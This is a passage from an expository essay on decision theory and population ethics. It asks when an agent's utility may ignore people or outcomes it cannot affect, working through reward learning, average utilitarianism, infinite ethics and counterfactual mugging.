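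The correct utility for a history is 100 times the probability, given that history, that the original survives. This is 70 if Dana presses green without the technician and 100, less the fee, if she presses it after the repair. Dana can therefore write her utility in terms of acts and observations. But this utility is the expected value of the hidden reward, so she can't calculate it without a world model that still distinguishes the original from the copy. Kosoy adds that rewards rewritten in this way are more complex, which may make learning much harder for a general-purpose algorithm.

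### A reward that comes after the last observation

The framework has the most trouble with agents that give up their own existence for something they value. In Kosoy's example, assassins shoot at a person protected by a robot bodyguard, and the robot can stop the bullets only by blocking them with its body. This may be its best option, even though it will never observe whether the person escaped.

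In the mathematics, actions and observations continue forever, so death has to be represented somehow. One option is a special observation that the agent always receives after death and never before. But then all deaths have the same observable consequences, which makes them a single instrumental state with a single reward, d.

No value of d gives the right behaviour. Suppose the reward at each step is 1 if the person is alive and 0 if not. The robot can block the bullets (which gives the person a 0.9 chance of survival), stand aside, or throw itself into a furnace while the person is shot. By the values its designers intended, these options are worth 0.9, 0 and 0 per step. If all the robot's deaths get the same reward d, the options are worth d, 0 and d. If d is positive, jumping into the furnace is worth as much as blocking the bullets. If d is negative, the robot stands aside, and if d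 is zero, it is indifferent among all three.

Kosoy also considers letting the agent continue as a "ghost" that observes the world but can't affect it. An AI system that watches a room through a camera might expect the video to continue after it is shut down. The outcomes would then differ in what the ghost observed, so they could have different rewards. Kosoy calls this a very fragile construct that is unlikely to guarantee reasonable behaviour.

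A third option is to allow unobservable rewards. The model then contains many dead states with the same observation but different rewards. Once dead, the robot can't move from one of these states to another, just as nobody could help the colonists once their ship was out of reach. But its last act while alive affects which one it enters, so it can choose one in which the person lives. Kosoy accepts that this handles self-sacrifice easily but removes any guarantee that the agent will learn.

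In Kosoy's preferred compromise, the agent's rewards must be instrumental while it is alive but may be anything once it is dead, and it relies on an adviser's knowledge about actions it could not undo. Kosoy thought it plausible that such an agent could be shown to learn, but left the proof for future work. The compromise also suggests a speculative account of human self-sacrifice, in which people who die for others follow what their society has taught them about outcomes they will not see. The account could not explain a decision by all of humanity to sacrifice itself, because there would be no one outside humanity to give advice.

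## Unreachable populations when value is not a simple sum

Nobody alive today can change how the ancient Egyptians lived, or how lives go in galaxies that light from Earth will never reach. The cancellation argument allows an agent to drop such people from its utility function if they contribute a separate term to a sum. Several well-known theories of value don't add people up this way, and on those theories the best choice may still depend on people whom no choice can affect.

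### Averages and square roots

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare, where welfare is a number for how well a person's whole life goes. Suppose an agent can't affect ten existing people but can add an eleventh with a welfare of 5. If the ten each have a welfare of 3, the average rises from 3 to 35/11, or about 3.18. If they each have a welfare of 7, it falls from 7 to 75/11, or about 6.82. Under this view, whether the agent should add the eleventh person depends on the welfare of the ten, even though the agent can't affect them.

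Without the ten, the agent could not make this comparison, because an empty population has no average. But suppose it must create either one person at 6 or three people at 5. If it has dropped the ten from its utility function, it compares an average of 6 with one of 5 and creates one person. With the ten included at 3 each, the averages are 36/11 (about 3.27) for one new person and 45/13 (about 3.46) for three, so it should have created three according to its original utility function.

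Even when the value of the world is the sum of the values of its parts, an agent's utility may not be. For example, a risk-averse agent's utility might be the square root of the total value in the world. Suppose this agent can either add 9 units for sure or toss a fair coin to add 0 or 25. If the rest of the world contains nothing of value, the sure option has utility 3 and the coin toss has an expected utility of 2.5, so the agent should take the 9 units. If the rest of the world contains 100 units, the sure option has utility √109, or about 10.44, and the coin toss has an expected utility of (√100 + √125)/2, or about 10.59, so the agent should toss the coin.

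The preference reverses because a square root curve is steep near zero and almost straight further out. Starting from 0, the first 9 units add 3 to utility and the next 16 add only 2. Starting from 100, the first 9 add 0.44 and the next 16 add 0.74, nearly in proportion to their number. In this example, the preference switches at a background of only about 2.2 units.

Some curved utility functions also let an agent ignore the background. If the utility of a total x is −e^(−x), a known background of b units multiplies every utility by e^(−b). Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking, so the agent can drop the background. Additive utility is therefore sufficient but not necessary for dropping it safely.

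### Ancient Egypt and present choices

An average utilitarian couple would need to know how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to have a child. Many philosophers find that absurd. Jeff McMahan raised the objection in 1981, and Parfit later added the Egyptian example, as Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023) recount in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*.

The objection is a demand for separability. A theory of value is separable if, for any populations X, Y and Z, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. The people in Z, who exist either way, then make no difference to the comparison. All additive theories are separable, including total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level utilitarianism is also additive. It adds up the amounts by which people's welfare exceeds a fixed level c, so a life below c makes the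 world worse. Tarsney and colleagues note that, given some other plausible assumptions, full separability implies that a theory is additive.

The philosopher Kalle Grill replied in 2023 with a theory that averages welfare only among people born at about the same time, then adds up the averages. Under this theory, the Egyptians no longer matter to a couple today, but they would have mattered to a couple in ancient Mesoamerica who could not have known that Egypt existed. Aliens born this year in a galaxy too distant for any contact would also matter to parents now. Special relativity adds a further problem, because observers in relative motion disagree about which distant births happen at the same time.

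Grill's theory also has a flaw that average and total utilitarianism both avoid. Suppose two people, with welfare 21 and 31, are born in one period and a third, with welfare 11, in the next. The period averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and everyone loses 1 unit, the first period contains one person at 30, and the second contains people at 20 and 10, who average 15. The sum is now 45, so the world is better on this theory, although everyone in it is worse off.

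Tarsney and colleagues don't conclude that every failure of separability is as bad as the Egyptian one. Someone might think it wrong to create a child who would be much poorer than the rest of the community, because the child would stand in unequal relations with them. That judgement depends on the lives of people the choice doesn't affect, but those people are plainly relevant to the child in a way the Egyptians are not. So the intuition behind the objection supports dropping people who have no connection with the choice, but doesn't by itself support dropping everyone the choice can't affect.

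### Long shots against an uncertain past

The Egyptian objection applies to theories of risk as well as to theories of welfare. Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for the view that any chance of a large enough prize, however small, is better than any sure gain. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that people who reject fanaticism must let their rankings depend on remote events that they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

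Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* gives the fuller argument, which uses uncertainty about the background. Suppose the choice is between a sure gain of 1 and a 1% chance of gaining 200, and nobody knows the total value of what happened in ancient Egypt, with the possible totals spread over thousands of units. For any target value of the whole world, the sure gain makes the difference only if the background falls short of the target by 1 unit or less. The 1% chance of 200 can make up any shortfall of up to 200 units, but does so only 1% of the time.

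If shortfalls within that range are all about equally likely, the long shot makes the difference about twice as often, since 1% of 200 is 2. If the distribution is wide enough and its tails thin out slowly enough, the long shot gives a better chance of reaching any given target. It is then the better option according to stochastic dominance, a principle that very few decision theorists reject.

By separability, if the long shot is better with the Egyptian background added, it must also be better without it. Someone who accepts stochastic dominance but prefers the sure gain when considering the two options alone must admit that uncertainty about Egypt would change which option is better. The same reasoning works for any two options with different expected values, so it counts against nearly all risk aversion, and Wilkinson accepts this. The agent with the square root function must give up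 either its caution or its indifference to the distant past. The exponential function doesn't solve the problem, because a background this uncertain makes its expected utility minus infinity for both options.

Wilkinson requires separability only for backgrounds that are statistically independent of the options. Jeffrey Russell had shown that an unrestricted version contradicts stochastic dominance if "better than" is transitive. A pair of bets shows why independence might matter. A bet on heads and an equal bet on tails can be equally good on their own. But for someone who already holds a bet on heads, a second bet on heads doubles the risk, while a bet on tails removes it. A risk-averse agent therefore has a reason to keep track of background events that are correlated with its options, even if it is willing to drop the rest.

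### How a large background turns averages into sums

The philosophers Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that a large enough background makes average utilitarianism agree with an additive theory. The proof is short. Let Z be a background population of |Z| people with average welfare c, and let X be a population that the agent might add, with |X| people and total welfare Tot(X). The new average exceeds the old one by

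(Tot(X) − c|X|) / (|X| + |Z|).

The numerator is the value of X on critical-level utilitarianism with c as the critical level. The denominator depends on the size of X, but if Z is very large, it is almost the same for every population that the agent could add. The ranking then follows the numerators. To be exact, write V for the critical-level value and suppose that V(X) is greater than V(Y). Average utilitarianism also ranks X above Y if

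|Z| > (|X| V(Y) − |Y| V(X)) / (V(X) − V(Y)).

The background population doesn't always have to be enormous. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, ten billion people live at welfare 1. An agent can raise them all to 2, or leave them at 1 and create new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, raising them gives an average of 2. Creating new people gives an average below 1.5, however many the agent creates, so an average utilitarian should help the existing people.

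We now add a background of people with an average welfare of 0 and set the number of possible new people to a trillion. The critical-level values are 20 billion for helping the existing people and 1,510 billion for creating new ones. By the formula, creating them is also better under average utilitarianism once the background exceeds about 3.4 billion people, only a third of the existing population. Even with no limit on the number of new people, the threshold stays near 3.3 billion.

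"Variable value" views, on which extra lives add less and less value as the population grows, also converge on critical-level utilitarianism. Several egalitarian theories converge on prioritarianism, an additive theory that gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. The results are much stranger for one theory that discounts people's welfare by rank, with the best off counting least. On that theory, adding one excellent life just below the best existing level can do harm that no number of still better lives would outweigh.

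The background still matters despite this convergence, because its average welfare becomes the critical level. Adding a life at 5 is good if that average is 0 but bad if it is 7. To make the choice, an average utilitarian needs to know only the size of the background and its average welfare, and if the background is very large, the average alone is nearly enough. An agent that keeps these two numbers can drop who the Egyptians were, when they lived and how equally welfare was distributed among them.

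### The size of the real background

Tarsney and Thomas define the background as the smallest number of people at each level of welfare across all the available options. This can be more than the number of people the agent can't affect. If a change to bus timetables alters which couples meet, it may replace one set of future children with another. If both sets have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they count as background even though the choice determined who was born, because on these theories only the number of lives at each level matters, not whose lives they are.

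They start their lower estimate of the real background with past mammals. At least 10¹¹ wild mammals are alive at any time. If one in ten dies each year, which is a low rate for wild animals, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out. The same method gives at least 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates over the last 500 million years. By comparison, fewer than 10¹⁰ humans are alive today, and about 10¹¹ have ever lived.

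Some people would count a mouse as less than one person. Weighting mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons reduces the estimate to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the present human population. This reply holds even if the weights are right. Tarsney and Thomas also object that such weights seem to conflict with impartiality, but that objection is weak because someone who gives a mouse less weight already denies that impartiality requires counting it equally.

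These backgrounds may be small compared with the future. Ten billion people at a time for another billion years would be about 10¹⁷ lives, and a civilisation that settled other galaxies could contain vastly more. But the whole universe is at least 100 times as large as the part people could ever reach. If civilisations are common, at least 99% of them are probably out of reach, and their combined population could exceed that of any future that began on Earth. Tarsney and Thomas regard this as far more speculative than their count of animals.

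The average welfare of the background is harder to estimate. If the background is mostly small animals that die young, the average is probably close to 0 and perhaps slightly negative. If it is mostly advanced alien civilisations, the average could be almost anything. This average is the most important number for an average utilitarian, but nobody can change it and nobody may ever be able to measure it.

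### Present welfare and the risk of extinction

To see what difference the background makes, Tarsney and Thomas ask how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. They express the answer as an exchange rate, which is the loss in the present generation's average welfare that a small reduction in risk would justify, divided by the size of that reduction.

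They assume a present population of 10¹⁰ with an average welfare of 1, and a future population of 10¹⁷ with an average welfare of 2 that will exist only if no catastrophe happens. The background population has an average welfare of 0, and the initial probability of catastrophe is 0.5. The agent maximises expected value.

| Theory | People in the background | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | 0 | 1.9999996 |
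| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 4,001 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 19,990,000 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, critical level 0 | Any number | 20,000,000 |

With no background, a one-in-a-billion reduction in the risk justifies giving up only two billionths of a unit of present welfare. With a background of 10¹³, it justifies giving up four millionths, and with 10²⁰, about 0.02, or 2% of people's current welfare.

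The middle row differs so much from the first because the background dilutes the present generation far more than the future one. Raising the present generation's welfare by 1 raises the overall average by only about 0.001 when there are 10¹³ others. But the future population is 10,000 times as large as the background, so adding it moves the average from about 0 to about 2. A background of 10²⁰ also dilutes the future population, and the exchange rate then depends on how many future people there would be.

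All these figures depend on the background population's average welfare being 0. If 10²⁰ unreachable people had an average of 3 instead, the exchange rate would be about minus ten million. Future people with welfare 2 would then lower the average, so an average utilitarian should be willing to give up other benefits to make extinction more likely. The welfare of unreachable people would therefore reverse the answer to whether extinction is worth preventing, even though every action would still have the same effects on everyone.

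Other people could create the background on purpose. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian. The two galaxies can exchange messages but can't otherwise interact. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of small animals with welfare close to 0 and send proof. The people of the Milky Way would then have to act almost as total utilitarians, which is what the Andromedans wanted. Total utilitarians can't be manipulated this way, because no background changes how they rank their own options. Tarsney and Thomas don't treat this vulnerability as a strong reason to reject average utilitarianism, since almost any agent can be exploited in some way.

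### Counting only the causal future

An average utilitarian could exclude the Egyptians by adopting the causal domain restriction, the rule that an agent should value only the part of the world its acts can causally influence. Nick Bostrom discussed the rule as a way to handle infinite totals, but it also applies to finite worlds. Each agent would average welfare only over its own future light cone, which leaves out past animals and aliens beyond the horizon.

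For an agent with additive utility, the restriction changes no choices, because it removes only terms that cancel when acts are compared. For an average utilitarian, it produces a different utility function, which can rank acts differently. Suppose ten people in the agent's light cone live at 3, and a thousand people outside it live at 7. Adding a life at 5 inside the light cone raises the average there from 3 to 3.18, but lowers the average for the whole world. Tarsney and Thomas object that consequentialists are supposed to make the world better. They find it hard to see why improving one's own light cone should count in favour of an act that makes the world as a whole worse.

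That objection will not persuade someone who never meant to improve the whole world. A second objection should, because it shows that agents who follow the restriction can defeat their own aims. Tarsney and Thomas adapt it from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. In their version, two agents, A and B, have perfect information, and each maximises average welfare within its own future light cone.

A acts first and must create either an early person, who has welfare 0 and dies before B acts, or a late person, who has welfare −1 and is alive after B acts. B then creates either three people with welfare 5 each or one person with welfare 6. Everyone is in A's causal future, but the early person is not in B's.

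| People created | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| Early person at 0, three people at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Early person at 0, one person at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Late person at −1, three people at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Late person at −1, one person at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If A creates the early person, B ignores that person and creates one person at 6, because 6 is more than 5. If A creates the late person, B creates three people at 5, because 3.5 is more than 2.5. A can predict this, so it creates the late person to get an average of 3.5 instead of 3. Both agents end up with 3.5, but the first row would have been better for both, with 3.75 for A and 5 for B.

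The trouble arises because B dropped the early person, much as Cara dropped her first spaceship. If B counted everyone, B's averages would match A's. B would then create three people at 5 after either choice, A would create the early person, and they would reach the first row. Two total utilitarians would also reach it, with or without the restriction.

This result is awkward because A and B accept the same theory and know the same facts. Agents with different goals often end up with results that neither wants, but here the restriction gives A and B different goals only because they act at different times. A binding promise by B to create three people whatever A did would solve the problem, and a habit of sticking to earlier plans might too. Either remedy requires B to act against the restricted average when choosing.

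Tarsney and Thomas also doubt that the restriction would remove enough people. Most decisions have almost no effect on how many wild animals will live at each level of welfare over the next century, even if they change which animals are born. Those animals, including at least 10¹² mammals and 10¹⁴ vertebrates, are in the agent's future light cone. When a donor decides how to spend a million dollars, most of the world's present and near-future people are background too. The restriction would therefore exclude the ancient Egyptians but still leave average utilitarianism with a large background population, at least for ordinary decisions. A choice that could determine whether humanity survives might have less background, because it affects so much of the future.

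### Lives that resemble each other

Some philosophers deliberately give up separability. *The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft by William MacAskill based on work with Tarsney, starts from the intuition that a world of many different excellent lives is better than one that repeats the same excellent life. No separable theory can capture this, because whether a new life adds variety depends on which other lives exist.

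The Saturation View arranges all possible types of life or experience on a map, with similar types close together. Each good life adds to a quantity called intensity at its own place and nearby. The value at each place rises with intensity, but more and more slowly, towards a fixed limit. The value of the world is the total of these values over the map, minus a similar total for bad lives.

A simplified version shows how the background population can change which choice is best. Let the value of each type be x/(x + 1), where x is the total welfare of all lives of that type, and ignore any effect on neighbouring types. An agent can create a musician with welfare 3 or a sailor with welfare 2. If neither type exists yet, the musician adds 0.75 and the sailor about 0.67, so the agent should create the musician. If a distant galaxy already contains one such musician, a second adds only 6/7 − 3/4,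 or about 0.11, so the agent should create the sailor.

But a distant population of farmers would make no difference to this choice, however large or happy it was. If two populations affect no common part of the map, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. An agent with this utility function could therefore drop all unreachable lives that are unlike any it might create. Forethought suggests that each type of life affects only a tiny part of the map, and that value rises almost in proportion to welfare until there are very many similar lives. Ordinary choices would then be nearly separable. The Egyptians would matter only if someone proposed creating lives very like theirs, and perhaps only if trillions of such lives had already existed.

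This failure of separability is much smaller than average utilitarianism's, where every life anywhere affects the average. But it is still a failure, as Tobias Häberli points out in a comment on MacAskill's summary post, also called *The Saturation View* (2026). If enough similar people exist elsewhere, a deep and happy life adds almost no value, and the person living it has no way to know. He adds that the theory's defenders can't easily dismiss cases with enormous populations as abnormal, because the main objection to total utilitarianism also depends on them.

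The implication is worse for suffering. In the simplified version, the first unit of a type of suffering subtracts 0.5 from the value of the world, while the hundredth subtracts about 0.0001. An agent could therefore have reason to permit torture for a trivial benefit if enough similar torture had already happened. Forethought calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and considers it the strongest argument against the view. According to the draft, any theory that limits how bad the world can be has a similar problem if agents maximise expected value.

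In a follow-up to *The Saturation View*, MacAskill defends letting other people's lives affect the value of a new life by comparing lives to moments within a single life. Most people would not want to repeat their best moment forever, so what has already happened to someone affects what would be good for them next. If the boundaries between people have no deep moral importance, the same could be true across lives. The comparison is weakest for the torture victim, because their pain is no milder if a stranger in another galaxy has felt something similar.

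## An infinite universe of which only a finite part can be changed

A total utilitarian can ignore the ancient Egyptians and the unreachable galaxies because they add the same amount to the value of every option, as long as that amount is finite. If the universe contains infinitely many people, their total welfare may be infinite or undefined, and then subtracting one option's total from another's gives no answer.

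Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, considers an infinite universe the most straightforward reading of the evidence. Astronomers have found no sign of an edge, and the space they can see looks flat, whereas a finite universe without an edge would have to curve back on itself or close up in some other way.

### Why every act can seem equally good

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) imagines a line of people that stretches forever in both directions. Happy people with welfare 1 alternate with unhappy people with welfare −1. An agent can raise one happy person's welfare to 2 or leave everyone as they are. Nobody else is affected, so it seems obvious that the agent should help.

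A total utilitarian can't reach this conclusion by comparing totals. The happy people add up to ∞ and the unhappy ones to −∞, and ∞ − ∞ is undefined. Pairing each happy person with an unhappy one gives (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, which is 0. Taking two happy people for each unhappy one gives (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + …, which grows without limit. Both sums can count everyone exactly once because both groups are infinite.

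If everyone on the line were happy, the total would be infinite with or without the extra unit. The average wouldn't change either, because the unit would be shared among infinitely many people. If no act can change the value of the world, ending world hunger is no better than causing a famine, a problem Bostrom calls infinitarian paralysis.

The problem also affects an agent that thinks the universe is probably finite. Suppose the agent is 99.99% sure that an act has some finite value k. The act's expected value is 0.9999k + 0.0001 × (∞ − ∞), which is undefined whatever k is. In Schwitzgebel's example, the agent cannot compare giving money to a good charity with using it to burn down a neighbour's house.

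Bostrom considers telling the agent to concentrate on the possibility that the world is finite, since only then can its choice change the total. The agent would then favour ending hunger over causing a famine. But if it were 99% sure the world was infinite, it would base every decision on the 1% chance that the world was finite, much like Arbital's agent that chose all its actions for their effects in a universe of fundamental atoms.

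### Counting only what an act changes

Under Bostrom's causal approach, the agent values only the changes its act causes. On the line of people, helping raises one person's welfare by 1 and changes nothing else, so the agent should help.

Under this approach, the agent ought to help even if it is certain that helping won't raise the world's total value, which is undefined whether or not it helps. Consequentialists, however, normally want to do good because it makes the world better. Bostrom counts this implication against the approach but allows that someone might accept it.

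His other, more damaging objection is that no agent should be certain that it can affect only finitely many lives. According to current physics, nothing travels faster than light, and an agent's future light cone probably contains a finite number of lives. Suppose an act is worth 5 if current physics is right, but has a one-in-a-million chance of making infinitely many people better off by 1 and infinitely many others worse off by 1. The expected change is 0.999999 × 5 + 0.000001 × (∞ − ∞), which is undefined, so the paralysis returns.

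Removing the harm doesn't fully solve this. A one-in-a-million chance of helping infinitely many people by 1 unit each has an infinite expected value, and so does a two-in-a-million chance, so the agent can't tell from expected value that the second is better.

The agent could instead count only its future light cone as a fixed rule, even if physics turned out to allow influence beyond it. Suppose physicists came to think it quite likely that a faster-than-light signal could warn a distant planet of a disaster. Under this rule, the agent would have no reason to send the warning. Bostrom thinks that is surely wrong, because people the agent can help matter wherever they are. The agent that stopped caring about the clock before it found the magnet made the same mistake.

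The decree may not remove the infinity. In some cosmological models, such as an endlessly repeating universe with infinite space, an agent could influence infinitely many people without sending any signal faster than light.

### Subtracting before adding

Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, use a principle that almost every theory of infinite value implies. They call anything that can have its own value a location, which might be a person or a point in space and time. Their Sum of Differences principle compares two outcomes by subtracting the values at each location and then adding up the differences:

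Σ [V₁(l) − V₂(l)], over all locations l.

If the sum is positive, the first outcome is better, and if it is 0, the two are equally good. A location that exists in only one outcome counts as 0 in the other. The sum may be infinite, but it must not depend on the order in which the agent adds the terms.

Tarsney and Wilkinson illustrate this with two outcomes that differ at only three locations:

| | l₁ | l₂ | l₃ | l₄ | l₅ | l₆ | l₇ | … |
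|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **O₁** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| **O₂** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| **O₁ − O₂** | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both outcomes have an infinite total, so comparing totals can't rank them. The differences, O₁ minus O₂ at each location, add up to −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so O₁ is better. The agent gets the same answer by looking only at the first three locations, where O₁ totals 2 and O₂ totals 1. On Bostrom's line, the difference is 1 for the person helped and 0 for everyone else, so helping is better.

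The original cancellation argument adds up the background and then subtracts the total from itself, which is impossible if the total is infinite. Sum of Differences subtracts the background from itself one location at a time, and each subtraction gives 0.

The people in the background keep their full value. If a faster-than-light warning could raise someone at l₆ from 1 to 2, the difference there would be 1, and the agent would count it without changing its rule. The principle also answers Bostrom's first objection, because it allows one world to be better than another without having a larger total. If only a larger total could make a world better, a world in which everyone has welfare 2 would be no better than one in which the same people all have welfare 1.

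Schwitzgebel objects to cancelling remote terms in this way, because ordinary algebra gives absurd results with infinite series. For example, subtracting 1 + 1 + 1 + … from itself term by term gives 0, but sliding the second copy along by one place leaves a 1 uncancelled. Sum of Differences rules out sliding one row of the table along, because each number belongs to a particular location.

The answer can still depend on what counts as a location. Bostrom describes a hotel with infinitely many rooms, where the guests' welfare follows the pattern 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … in one outcome and 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, … in another. Compared room by room, the first outcome is better, because the differences are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, …, which add up to infinity. But the guests could turn the first pattern into the second by swapping rooms, without changing anyone's welfare. Compared guest by guest, every difference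 would then be 0. An agent therefore has to decide whether it values people or places before it can tell which differences cancel.

Knutzen's *Every History* raises a doubt that remains even if the principle works. In an infinite universe, every physically possible finite history probably happens somewhere. Someone who helps a stranger called Ayumi knows that some of their duplicates elsewhere refuse to help Ayumi's duplicates. Leaving aside any link between the duplicates' choices, helping her doesn't change how often people like her get help. Knutzen therefore asks why it should matter, from an impartial point of view, which of these histories the helper is in.

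Knutzen concludes that a duty to promote value can only mean promoting it "around here", and suggests that we may have reason to help Ayumi out of respect for her, not to improve the world. A defender of Sum of Differences can reply that this particular Ayumi is better off and nobody else is worse off. That reply depends on caring about who is well off, not only about the overall pattern of good and bad lives in the universe.

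### Effects that nobody can predict

Schwitzgebel argues that almost every act changes infinitely many lives. Raising a hand deflects photons, and some of them escape into space. If the future is endless, chance will eventually assemble new galaxies from scattered matter. In one of them, an effect of the raised hand will trigger a telescope's detector, and an astronomer will win a prize as a result. Keeping the hand still would have infinitely many different effects, good and bad.

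Tarsney and Wilkinson deal with such ripples by comparing probabilities. Nobody can tell whether raising a hand makes any particular distant life better or worse, so each possible result has the same probability whether or not the hand goes up. Under their second principle, Sum of Value-Probability Differences, the agent multiplies each value a location might have by the difference in that value's probability between the two options, then adds up the results over all values and locations.

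Suppose l₁ has value 2 for certain under the first option, but only a 0.5 chance of value 2 under the second. l₂ has a 0.5 chance of value 2 under the first option only, and l₃ has the same chance under the second option only. Otherwise these three locations have value 0. Every other location has a 0.5 chance of value 1 under both options. In the first option's advantage over the second, l₁ adds 2 × 0.5 = 1, l₂ adds 1 and l₃ subtracts 1. Every other location adds 0, even if the choice determines which of them turn out well, so the first option is better by 1.

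A distinction can therefore count as unaffectable here even though an act physically changes the result. Schwitzgebel proposes discounting remote consequences or ignoring them beyond some limit. That seems unnecessary when every remote difference in probability is 0, because zeros add up to 0 in any order.

### Why inaccessible value might not matter

David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argue more directly that value beyond an agent's reach poses no problem for decisions. They hold that a decision's value depends only on the difference it makes. Under current physics, each act can affect only a finite region for a finite time, so that difference is finite. Everything else is the same whichever option the agent chooses, so it doesn't matter whether its total value is infinite.

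Manheim and Sandberg apply similar reasoning to Boltzmann brains, which are minds that might form by chance from scattered particles long after the stars have burned out. Present acts could alter these minds, but nobody can predict how, so their value cancels when options are compared. Manheim and Sandberg allow one exception. An act that might destroy space-time could prevent all of these minds from forming. Their value would then no longer cancel, and whether the act was good or bad might depend on whether their lives would be good or bad on balance.

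The argument succeeds if an agent's influence is certain to be finite, and Sum of Differences shows how to make the comparison. But it has the same weakness as Bostrom's causal approach. Manheim and Sandberg admit that they can't rule out that physics is wrong in a way that allows infinite influence. They propose disregarding any event so improbable that no possible evidence could convince a rational observer it had happened. They set the limit at odds of about 1 in e^(10¹²³).

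A reader of Manheim and Sandberg's post *The upper limit of value* puts the chance that people are wrong about physics being finite above 0.1%, which is far too large for an agent that maximises expected value to disregard. Manheim and Sandberg also question whether an agent has to maximise expected value when the uncertainty is about the laws of physics, since it can't rely on good and bad outcomes averaging out over many such bets. This could save their conclusion, but the agent would have to give up the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty.

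### When an act might affect infinitely many people

Tarsney and Wilkinson take the possibility of infinite influence seriously. For example, humanity's descendants might learn to create new universes, so an act that makes human survival more likely might also make it more likely that infinitely many people will exist.

Some of these cases are easy. If everyone in the infinite population would have welfare 1, raising the probability that this population exists from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.01 to expected welfare at every location. The sum of these gains is infinite whatever order they are added in, so the act is an improvement.

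Other cases need a small adjustment. Suppose an act raises the probability that everyone in the population has welfare 2 from 0.050 to 0.051 and lowers the probability that they all have welfare 1 from 0.050 to 0.049. This is clearly better, but each location contributes +0.002 and −0.001, and the sum of infinitely many such terms depends on their order. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring each value from a baseline of 1. The contributions are then +0.001 and 0, and their sum is infinite in any order.

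No such adjustment helps if the population would alternate between 1 and −1, like the people on Bostrom's line. Raising the population's probability by 0.01 adds 0.01 at half the locations and subtracts 0.01 at the other half, so the sum again depends on the order of addition. These people cancel out of the comparison if they exist whatever the agent does, but the agent can't compare its options if it can affect whether they exist. Tarsney and Wilkinson's principles also give no ranking when the choice determines which of two such populations might exist.

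Another undecided case is an act that makes a future society more likely to have welfare levels 2, 6, 2, 6, … instead of 3, 4, 3, 4, …. If the agent counts people in neighbouring pairs, the first pattern is better, by 8 to 7. But if the agent counts three people from odd-numbered positions for each one from an even-numbered position, which also eventually includes everyone, the second pattern is better, by 13 to 12.

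Choosing what to eat for breakfast probably doesn't raise these difficulties, but choices about humanity's survival may. *On infinite ethics* likewise identifies the hard problem as how to value different infinite outcomes and gambles over them. Suppose a ranking must prefer a world in which everyone is better off, and must not change when finitely many people swap welfare levels. Tarsney and Wilkinson report that mathematicians have proved that any ranking meeting these two modest conditions either leaves some pairs of worlds unranked or has no finite description, so it can't be written as an explicit rule.

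### Infinite totals that can be subtracted

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) gives infinite worlds totals that an agent can subtract from one another. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include many different infinite ones. The sequence of a series' running totals defines its total. For 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, …, and this sequence defines an infinite number called ω. Two sequences that agree from some point onwards define the same number.

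In Tarsney and Wilkinson's table, O₁ has the running totals 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, …, which define ω − 1. O₂ has 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, …, which define ω − 2. The difference is 1, as before. Adding c units at one location raises the total by exactly c, so the original cancellation argument works again. Bostrom had tried a similar construction in 2011.

For the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, the running totals are 1, 0, 1, 0, …. The total is either 1 or 0, depending on an arbitrary choice made in constructing the hyperreal numbers. Making one person happier by 1 unit adds 1 in either case. But raising the probability that the whole population exists by 0.01 adds either 0.01 or nothing, so the value of that change remains undecided.

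The method also requires an order in which to add. Moments in time have one, but for people spread through space the agent has to choose a central point and count outwards from it, and no point is physically special. *Evaluating the Infinite* offers no way to apply the method to an infinite set of people without such an arrangement.

Economists face a similar problem when they try to rank infinite sequences of generations by giving each a number. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) considers rankings that treat generations alike and give a higher number whenever all but finitely many generations are better off. Such rankings exist for exactly the same sets of utility levels as rankings that treat generations alike but meet a weaker requirement, which is to give a higher number whenever every generation is better off. Neither requirement applies when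 an agent can help only finitely many people.

*Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) argues that a rational agent that wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others. If this is right, the agent's utility function can't give everyone equal weight, even if the agent can affect all of them.

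## A bargain whose benefit lies in an outcome that did not happen

A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging casts doubt on whether a utility function can safely drop differences between worlds that an agent once thought possible but has since ruled out by observation. Unlike distant people in an infinite universe, the people in these worlds don't exist, so nobody can help or harm them. Dropping these differences therefore looks even safer than dropping the ancient Egyptians from the utility function.

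### The mugging

In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), an honest and reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the predictor is asking for the money.

| Policy | Result on tails | Result on heads | Expected value before the toss |
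|---|---|---|---|
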